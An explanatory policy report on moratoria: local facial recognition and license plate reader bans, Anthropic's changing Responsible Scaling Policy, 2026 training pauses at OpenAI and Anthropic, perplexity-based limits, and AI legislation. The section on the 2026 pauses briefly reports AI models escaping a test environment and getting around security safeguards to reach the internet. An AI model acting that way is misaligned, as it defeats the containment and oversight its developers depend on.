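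Even that range holds only if the places decided independently, and they did not. Seven of the 25 are in Massachusetts, where the same ACLU chapter campaigned in town after town. Easthampton passed its ordinance a week after Boston did, and according to the Tenth Amendment Center, the two have similar exceptions for evidence from outside agencies.

A count of the rules also gives Easthampton, with about 16,000 residents, the same weight as California, and most of the many places where bans lasted are small. Four states restricted the police themselves: California, Virginia, Vermont and Maine. About 50 million people lived in those states in 2020, but only two million of them, or 4%, lived in Vermont and Maine, where the restriction has stayed in force throughout.

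### Maine, Boston and Portland

Maine has the strictest statewide rule on facial recognition that nobody has loosened. Since October 2021 it has forbidden state and local agencies to use the technology or to have others use it for them. Police may still ask the FBI or the state's Bureau of Motor Vehicles to run a search if they have probable cause to believe that an unknown person in a photograph committed a serious crime. They may also ask for help identifying missing or dead people. A match alone cannot justify an arrest. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) gives Maine and six other states its highest rating for combining several strong limits.

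The Maine law addresses two weaknesses of the city bans. It covers requests, so an officer cannot get around it by emailing a colleague in the next town, and the agencies that run permitted searches must log them. Evidence obtained in violation is also inadmissible in court, whereas Boston's equivalent rule does not apply to criminal trials. The permitted searches probably helped the law last because they give police a legal way to try to identify a murderer. Vermont's exception for child exploitation cases probably helped its law in the same way. Maine also has one of the lowest rates of violent crime in the country, so its law has never faced the pressure that New Orleans's ban did.

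Boston's council passed its ban on face surveillance 13 to 0 and the mayor approved it, according to the Massachusetts Pirate Party's *Boston and Easthampton Ban Face Surveillance* (2020). The police did not use the technology, but had asked to keep video software with face features they could switch off. The council addressed the risk from such software in 2021. Biometric Update's *Red or blue, US communities want brakes on government use* reports that the council required police to get approval before using new surveillance technology, or before using existing technology in ways that approximate a biometric system.

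State law also supports Boston's ban. Since July 2021, police anywhere in Massachusetts have generally needed a court order for a facial recognition search, so repealing the ban would give Boston police less than repeal gave police in New Orleans. Boston also had only 24 homicides in 2024, its fewest in decades.

Portland, Oregon, is better evidence of durability because its two ordinances came under more pressure. Homicides there more than doubled, the mayor wanted help identifying violent demonstrators, and the ordinance on businesses hurt at least one company, the convenience store chain Jacksons, which had been scanning customers' faces at the door. Both ordinances survived. The ban for city bureaus would end if the city adopted a privacy framework, but the city does not seem to have done so, and the ban remains in force through inaction.

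### Proposition E

San Francisco's ban remains in the city code, but voters have loosened related limits on police. In March 2024, about 54% of voters approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot amid anger over theft and public disorder. It gave police more freedom to chase cars, fly drones and install cameras in public places.

The lasting change was that opponents of a new police surveillance technology now need a majority on the Board of Supervisors to end its use. Under the 2019 ordinance, police needed the board to approve a policy before they used any new surveillance technology. Under Proposition E, they can use it for a year first, and can then continue unless the board votes the policy down.

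Proposition E did not repeal the ban on facial recognition. Civil liberties groups warned that the new cameras and drones could carry the technology without the board's approval, but two months after the vote a police spokesman still described the department's earlier search requests as violations. The table lists San Francisco's ban as narrowed because of exceptions the board added in December 2019, not because of Proposition E.

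### San Diego switches off its license plate readers

While facial recognition bans changed little, a new campaign began against automated license plate readers. These cameras photograph every passing car, and software records the plate number, time and place in a database that police can search. The campaign's largest target is Flock Safety, which supplies thousands of police agencies and lets them search one another's records.

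On November 16, 2026, San Diego's council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to stop police from using license plate readers, and 5 to 2 to end authorization for the streetlight cameras that carried them. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to shut off such a network, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune report reposted by PANA, an immigrant group that had campaigned for the vote.

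The council had approved the same technology a year earlier. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) traces the change to three members who had voted yes in 2025. Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support in October, when a committee voted to end the contract. Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert followed in November, after learning that internal investigators had used the readers to track a police officer and a domestic violence victim he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship with. Their switch made the majority veto-proof.

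The police replied that they had used the readers in six internal investigations, each tied to a specific allegation, and that their rules allowed this. That defense may have made things worse, because if the rules permitted investigators to track a crime victim's car, enforcing them better would not have solved the problem. Mayor Todd Gloria announced before the meeting that he would not veto the decision.

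Immigration enforcement and data sharing had been eroding support for the cameras for months. Lilly Irani, a professor who campaigned against them, told the Union-Tribune that residents had come to see that "this is a national data-sharing network". Sharing between agencies had let officers in Austin get around a ban, but it gave San Diego residents a reason to want one, because they feared that federal agents would use the city's data.

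Opponents could act on that fear because San Diego's surveillance ordinance requires the council to review each police technology every year. They did not have to persuade anyone to hold a vote, only to be ready for one, and the council president moved it up from December when the tracking became public. The review forced members to take a position, which Baltimore's council did not have to do when its moratorium ran out. Unlike a sunset clause, it would have left the readers in place if members had done nothing.

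By noon the next day, everyone in the police department except two administrators had lost access. The city is working with Flock to erase everything that officers had not already saved as evidence, and the hardware supplier will take down the cameras. San Diego shut down an earlier network of about 3,000 streetlight cameras in 2020, after a similar campaign by the same coalition, and had a new network within about three years. That history suggests that the latest restriction would not be hard to reverse, although Patashnik's theory predicts that dismantling equipment makes reversal hard.

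### New Bedford and Providence

Flock license-plate cameras in New Bedford, Massachusetts, stopped operating in August 2026, before the city council had passed any ban. In September the council passed a temporary ordinance to keep them off. Council member Shane Burgo said he wanted "tangible" regulation rather than a permanent ban (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). On October 8, the city told Flock that it would let the contract expire on November 12 (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*).

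Mayor Jon Mitchell vetoed the council's measure and proposed his own ordinance, which would have allowed license plate readers under restrictions. He said it could be a national model, but an ACLU lawyer disagreed (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*). On November 25 the council overrode the veto, 8 to 3. Mitchell accused the council of throwing "the baby out with the bathwater" and depriving residents of a widely used tool that police need to protect them.

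Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026) takes the margin as a sign of broad support, but the eight votes were the minimum for a two-thirds majority on the 11-member council. Bianchi describes the vetoed measure as a temporary ban, so it may be a moratorium that the council will have to revisit.

Providence, Rhode Island, is one vote short of the same result. Its council voted 9 to 3 on December 3 to prohibit license plate readers, but Mayor Brett Smiley has promised to veto the ban, and overriding him would take ten votes (News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026)). Smiley argues that the cameras help investigations and deter crime (Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock License Plate Readers* (2026)).

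The Providence ordinance would cover more than the city's 60 Flock cameras. The definition quoted in *Providence residents debate ALPRs at Council meeting* (Ahlquist, 2026) includes any software or database that automatically searches or shares plate information for investigations. Read literally, that would apply to an officer who logs in to another city's system, the workaround that Austin's police found. Toll collection, parking and authorized traffic enforcement are exempt, which keeps several possible opponents from fighting the ordinance.

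Councils are also imposing limits short of a ban. In October the council in Troy, New York, overrode its mayor's veto of a law restricting license plate readers, according to WAMC's *Troy council overrides mayor's license plate camera law veto* (2026).

The San Diego and Providence votes are stronger evidence of political will than Boston's in 2020, because police in both cities were using the cameras and wanted to keep them. New Bedford's vote is more like Boston's, since its cameras were already off.

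### The federal moratorium bill

Congress can restrict federal agencies, which cities cannot do. On September 25, 2026, five Democrats reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would bar federal agencies from using facial recognition and similar technologies until Congress explicitly authorized them, as Kimery (2026) explains in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*. States and cities would lose certain federal grants unless they passed matching restrictions. That would pressure police in places that never considered a ban, though departments that can do without the money could ignore the pressure.

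The bill has no sunset clause, and the default outcome is the same as under Virginia's 2021 act. Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) noted that the first version had no sunset clause. According to Common Dreams, an earlier version also let people sue over misuse of their data and left states free to pass their own laws, so it would have set a minimum rather than preempting stricter local bans.

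Its prospects are poor. Four lawmakers introduced it in 2020, eight in 2021, eight in 2023 and five in 2026, none of them Republicans. The current version will expire when this Congress ends in early January. A narrower bill from February 2026 would stop only the two main immigration agencies from using the technology and make them delete the data they hold (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026)). In October one of the moratorium's sponsors, Rashida Tlaib, proposed a separate bill against buying license plate readers and similar systems, according to CBS News' *Rep. Rashida Tlaib introduces bill to prohibit federal funding for Flock technology*.

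The moratorium's sponsors cite two lawsuits that the ACLU filed in 2026, in Maryland in April and in Florida in June, on behalf of people whom police arrested after false matches. They also rely on NIST's 2019 findings about false positives (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Two suits cannot show how often such arrests happen, but they do show that false matches still harm people seven years after the first bans, despite much better software.

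More lawsuits are likely, partly because of rules that fell short of a ban. People can sue over a false match only if they learn of it, and Laperruque counts five states, including Maryland, that require defendants to be told. Such rules also produce evidence for the next campaign, which is self-reinforcing feedback that most moratoria lack.

### Erosion or a swing

The dates fit a swing between tighter and looser restrictions on police surveillance better than they fit steady erosion. Most of the 2019–2021 bans are still in place, and councils are passing new limits. Scandal and protest brought the first bans. Violent crime helped end some of them in 2022, when Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* judged that the trend toward bans had stalled. Proposition E followed two years later. By 2026, with crime low and fear of federal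 immigration agents high, councils turned against license plate readers.

Falling crime alone had not brought back any ban. But in 2025 and 2026, opponents of surveillance could point to frightening events of their own.

The swing has been uneven, however. No city that lifted a facial recognition ban has voted to restore it, and Virginia's ban returned only because the law that replaced it expired. States have mostly set conditions on the technology rather than banning it. Laperruque counts 12 states with limits on police use in 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024, including the first two to require warrants, Montana and Utah. Federal use has kept growing, and Mills reports that border officers are extending facial recognition to all foreign travelers this year. On the night San Diego's council voted to drop the plate readers, it also renewed its approval of dozens of other police surveillance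 technologies.

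## AI companies' pauses and promises to pause, 2023–2026

In an open letter published on March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that covered all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

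No major laboratory agreed to the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing its schedule and did not promise to pause. Google kept training its Gemini models. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The signatories had asked competitors to stop at the same time, whether or not their next models were dangerous, so a laboratory that trusted its own safeguards had little reason to join.

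### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023, three days before the six months would have run out. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched them with increasingly strict sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause only if a model was about to cross a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. It would then stop developing and releasing that model until they were. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the company's description of the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate protections were in place.

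Supporters hoped that people who disagreed about how dangerous AI would become could still agree on such conditions, and that governments would later make them law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. By early 2026, eleven other companies had one, according to Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research center.

The promise had an exception from the start. In a footnote to the 2023 version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also have to press the US government to act. Several rivals were close behind, so this could easily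 happen.

Anthropic seems never to have paused under the policy. In May 2025 it could not rule out that a new model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it switched on the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. These were ready and affordable, so the promise to pause did not apply.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic withdrew the promise on February 24, 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which included the strongest safeguards. Anthropic said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

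Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described three practical difficulties. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, federal policy had shifted toward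 competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that the highest levels called for. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model had not crossed a danger threshold because, as Williams and Freund explain, declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. Any company that judges its own condition for pausing has the same incentive. Axon had an incentive to decide that its condition for resuming had been met when it concluded in 2025 that face matching was accurate enough to try again.

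These reasons are not equally good. Ambiguous tests justify writing better thresholds or letting outsiders judge them, but they don't show that a pause would be wrong once a threshold had clearly been crossed. The argument from competition applies even then, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had rivals.

### What replaced it

Some of the new commitments are unconditional. Anthropic promised to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it considers its models' risks justified. It also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. The promise to delay now appears only in an appendix on competitors and depends on what other companies do.

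| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
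| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay may never apply. They require either clear evidence that Anthropic is well ahead or strong evidence that all its closest competitors are safe. Its chief executive says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and the competitors would have to supply the evidence of their own safety. The most likely situation is a close race in which at least one developer has weak safeguards, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case.

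The meaning of "highly capable" also matters, and Anthropic has changed it. In February the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would have been without them.

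Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic would now pause at all. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and the current text adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Amazon gained the same freedom in 2021 when it removed the end date from its moratorium on police use of face matching. This freedom lets a company act quickly but gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to.

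### The charge of a broken promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Some recalled employees telling them that the RSP would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course, and said people had taken jobs there because they believed this. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to stop. They also argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the terms whenever they become inconvenient.

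Defenders pointed to the exception for reckless competitors and to Anthropic's repeated statements that the policy would change. Neither point fully answers the charge because, as Williams and Freund observe, Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and did not correct people who took it that way.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new version at first but later came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, but it believed it would then lose its influence. It could keep the promise and invoke the exception, which would tempt it to play down the danger. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks, which was the choice they preferred. They welcomed the Risk Reports, which cover some unreleased models as well as public ones, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard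 already in place.

They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause attracts scrutiny that publishing a worrying report does not. They also fear that other developers will weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They were less alarmed than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. That is a fair defense of the decision to be candid in 2026, but it also implies that the critics who doubted the promise in 2023 were right.

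In the terms used for moratoria generally, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause by exception in 2024 and repealed it in 2026. Both changes came before the promise had delayed the company's training by even a day.

### The pauses of 2026

Within nine months of the repeal, both leading American developers had stopped some of their work anyway.

| | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for ending |
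|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model got out of its test environment | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Apparently just the end of the two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An internal model gained unauthorized internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | None announced in advance, it seems |
| Anthropic, next model | No incident | Pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |
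| Anthropic, releases | Concern about misuse | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better filters against misuse |
| Anthropic, research | No incident | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Automatic |

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, which occupies a large share of a company's chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as fixing software, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A company can stop one stage and continue the other.

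*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety after a model escaped. The pause covered only some reinforcement learning. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had to stop again about a month later because a model had got around security safeguards to reach the internet. The September halt was much broader and lasted 11 days. The two incidents may have had different causes, but the second suggests that two weeks had not been enough to make OpenAI's systems secure.

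Anthropic announced its measures on November 30, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. The main aims were to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

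None of the three situations in the appendix on competitors seems to have required this delay. Anthropic was using the discretion it claimed in April, and the delay is the best evidence that the company was still willing to pause after it gave up the promise. But Anthropic does not seem to have published a test for when its security and alignment will be good enough, so nobody outside the company will be able to tell in January whether it has met that condition or is only going ahead because the date has arrived.

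The hold on releases probably costs Anthropic the most revenue, because customers have to wait for better models. It does less to slow research, because after 14 days Anthropic can use an unreleased model to help design the next one. The longer the hold lasts, the further Anthropic's internal models may get ahead of those that outsiders can test.

These pauses are better evidence that companies will accept losses than the facial recognition pauses were, because companies such as Axon and Amazon gave up little business in those. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work they were doing or about to do, while competing directly with each other. But OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and nobody has yet seen either company hold back for months while a rival moved ahead.

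It is also hard to know what would have happened without a pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception. The first commenter's doubt is reasonable, since the United States began its 1958 nuclear test moratorium the day after completing a test series. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of employees. They could check Anthropic's training schedule, if the company lets them report on it.

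### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up half that lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese developer.

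The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, measured the delay differently and got a far smaller number. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's simulations the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The main assumption is that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still test new methods on smaller models, with help from existing AI, and use what they discover in the run that starts in January. They mainly lose the help that the next model would have given them if it had arrived on time. If that model would have made research 6% faster, to take an illustrative figure, then working without it for six weeks would lose them 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half, days of progress. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

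By the same method, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, because it would apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that if companies kept waiting 14 days each time while AI progress accelerated, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

| Waiting period for each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
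|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90 days | About 2 months later | About 5 months later | No estimate |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's model and so is not independent confirmation. Lifland gives ranges for waits of 60 to 90 days, and the table matches the low end of each range to 60 days and the high end to 90. He stresses that the uncertainty is high. For these longer waits, he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic adopted its wait as an experiment, and it covers only models that advance the frontier.

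In a rougher calculation, the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate Anthropic from losing control of its AI (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). If no progress happened during each 14-day wait, the company would gain 84 days in total. He considers this hopelessly inadequate, and he thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half of his, although the two calculations have different endpoints. Gould and Bostock assume that researchers keep working during each wait, using the previous AI, which is only slightly worse.

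Amodei is describing what Anthropic gives up by delaying, and Lifland how much longer the world has to prepare, but the two are connected. If the delay sets Anthropic's research back only two or three days, it sets the company back equally little in the race to the most powerful systems, and the sacrifice is smaller than six weeks suggests. Customers will wait the full six weeks longer for the next product. The delay may also improve safety in a way the estimate leaves out, because a model trained with better security is harder to steal whenever it arrives.

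Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, though he does not claim that short delays are enough. He still considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland's group would rather halt AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

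### Limits measured by perplexity

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the leading companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a limit that the companies would raise in steps, with safeguards required before each one.

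Like Anthropic's 2023 promise, this proposal would have developers stop at a certain capability until their safeguards catch up. But it would bind all developers at once, which addresses Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise. To avoid ambiguous thresholds, OpenAI suggests using a number that every developer already calculates.

That number is perplexity. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how surprised it is by the tokens that actually follow. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely options. If it gives the correct token a quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm. For *n* tokens to which the model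 gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that better prediction is the main source of new abilities, since most other techniques only make use of what a model learned in pretraining. He published OpenAI's results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to encourage others to do the same, though this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

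In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyze results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They find that log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

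Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the figure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which in natural logarithms is a perplexity of about 2. Crossing that range would have taken a model eleven months at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one. Companies would have to agree on a limit very quickly to stop any of them within the range. The same figures give some support to Amodei, because six weeks at OpenAI's current rate brings as much improvement as almost ten months did before.

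Pachocki proposes that developers not cross the limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects those monitors to become less reliable.

Comparing different companies' models would be difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 1.4. If one splits the word into two tokens, it scores 0.7 per token. If the other splits it into three, it scores about 0.47 and looks much more advanced. Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this problem, but the companies would also need a shared test that no model had seen in training, and OpenAI can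 hardly give its private code to competitors.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarizes four problems that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Besides the difficulty of comparison, the measure does not show which dangerous things a model can do, it misses advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could cheat, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within a limit. They would still welcome a perplexity limit as one part of a slowdown, partly because a number is harder to manipulate than a company's written case that its model is safe.

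Perplexity doesn't measure advances made after pretraining. This is probably the most serious of these problems, because it would remain even if everyone obeyed the limit honestly. A developer that had reached the limit could stop pretraining and keep improving its model with reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI partly paused in August. Similarly, the nuclear powers moved their testing underground after the 1963 treaty.

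## Lobbying and legislation over an AI pause, 2023–2026

No legislature has yet ordered AI developers to pause. The legislatures of California and New York came closest when each passed a bill forbidding companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. This prohibition resembled the conditional pause that Anthropic once promised. California's governor vetoed the bill there, and New York's governor signed that state's bill only after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition.

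### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The original bill would also have created a state agency to oversee developers and made it perjury to lie in a safety certification.

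The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. In August, Wiener removed the agency and the perjury penalty and restricted the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for many of these changes and afterwards said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

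Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. An earlier draft also required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped that requirement before the final vote.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
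| State and year | California, 2024 | California, 2025 | New York, June 2025 | New York, agreed December 2025 |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not restricted | Forbidden | Not restricted |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

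For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act followed the same course in less time. Technology companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it, and she proposed replacing most of its text with the text of California's law. The version she and the legislature agreed on keeps a shorter reporting deadline than California's and adds a state office to oversee developers, starting in January 2027.

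Both states kept the duty to publish but dropped the power to stop a release. A count of repeals, like the one for facial recognition bans, would miss this erosion because it happened before the rules took effect. It may not be permanent, however. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

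### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes some uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and grading exams, as high-risk. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, keep records and let people oversee them. Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

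In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the EU's AI Act. The European Commission said there would be no pause, but that November it proposed one, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments backed delaying the rules for most high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for products by 12 months, to August 2, 2028.

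The high-risk duties are standing rules rather than a moratorium, but their postponement complicates two lessons from earlier cases. California's restriction on facial recognition lapsed because its supporters needed a majority to keep it. In Europe the duties would have started automatically, so their opponents needed majorities to postpone them, and they found them within months. A favorable default therefore protects a restriction only while its opponents lack the votes to change it. Delay also had a different effect in Europe. Slow work by standards bodies gave companies more time without the restriction, whereas American officials' slowness in writing rules for gain-of-function research had prolonged the halt.

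### Preemption

Congress can override state laws such as SB 53. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, and a compromise that would have cut it to five years failed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

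That margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort for the moratorium, voted to remove it once its failure was clear. Supporters tried again that autumn but could not get it into the annual defense bill.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. It did not cancel any state law. Doing so generally requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The privacy organization EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

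Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a newer proposal, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, it would set federal rules, including an audit of the largest developers every six months. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, a reaction that Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) calls a revolt. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

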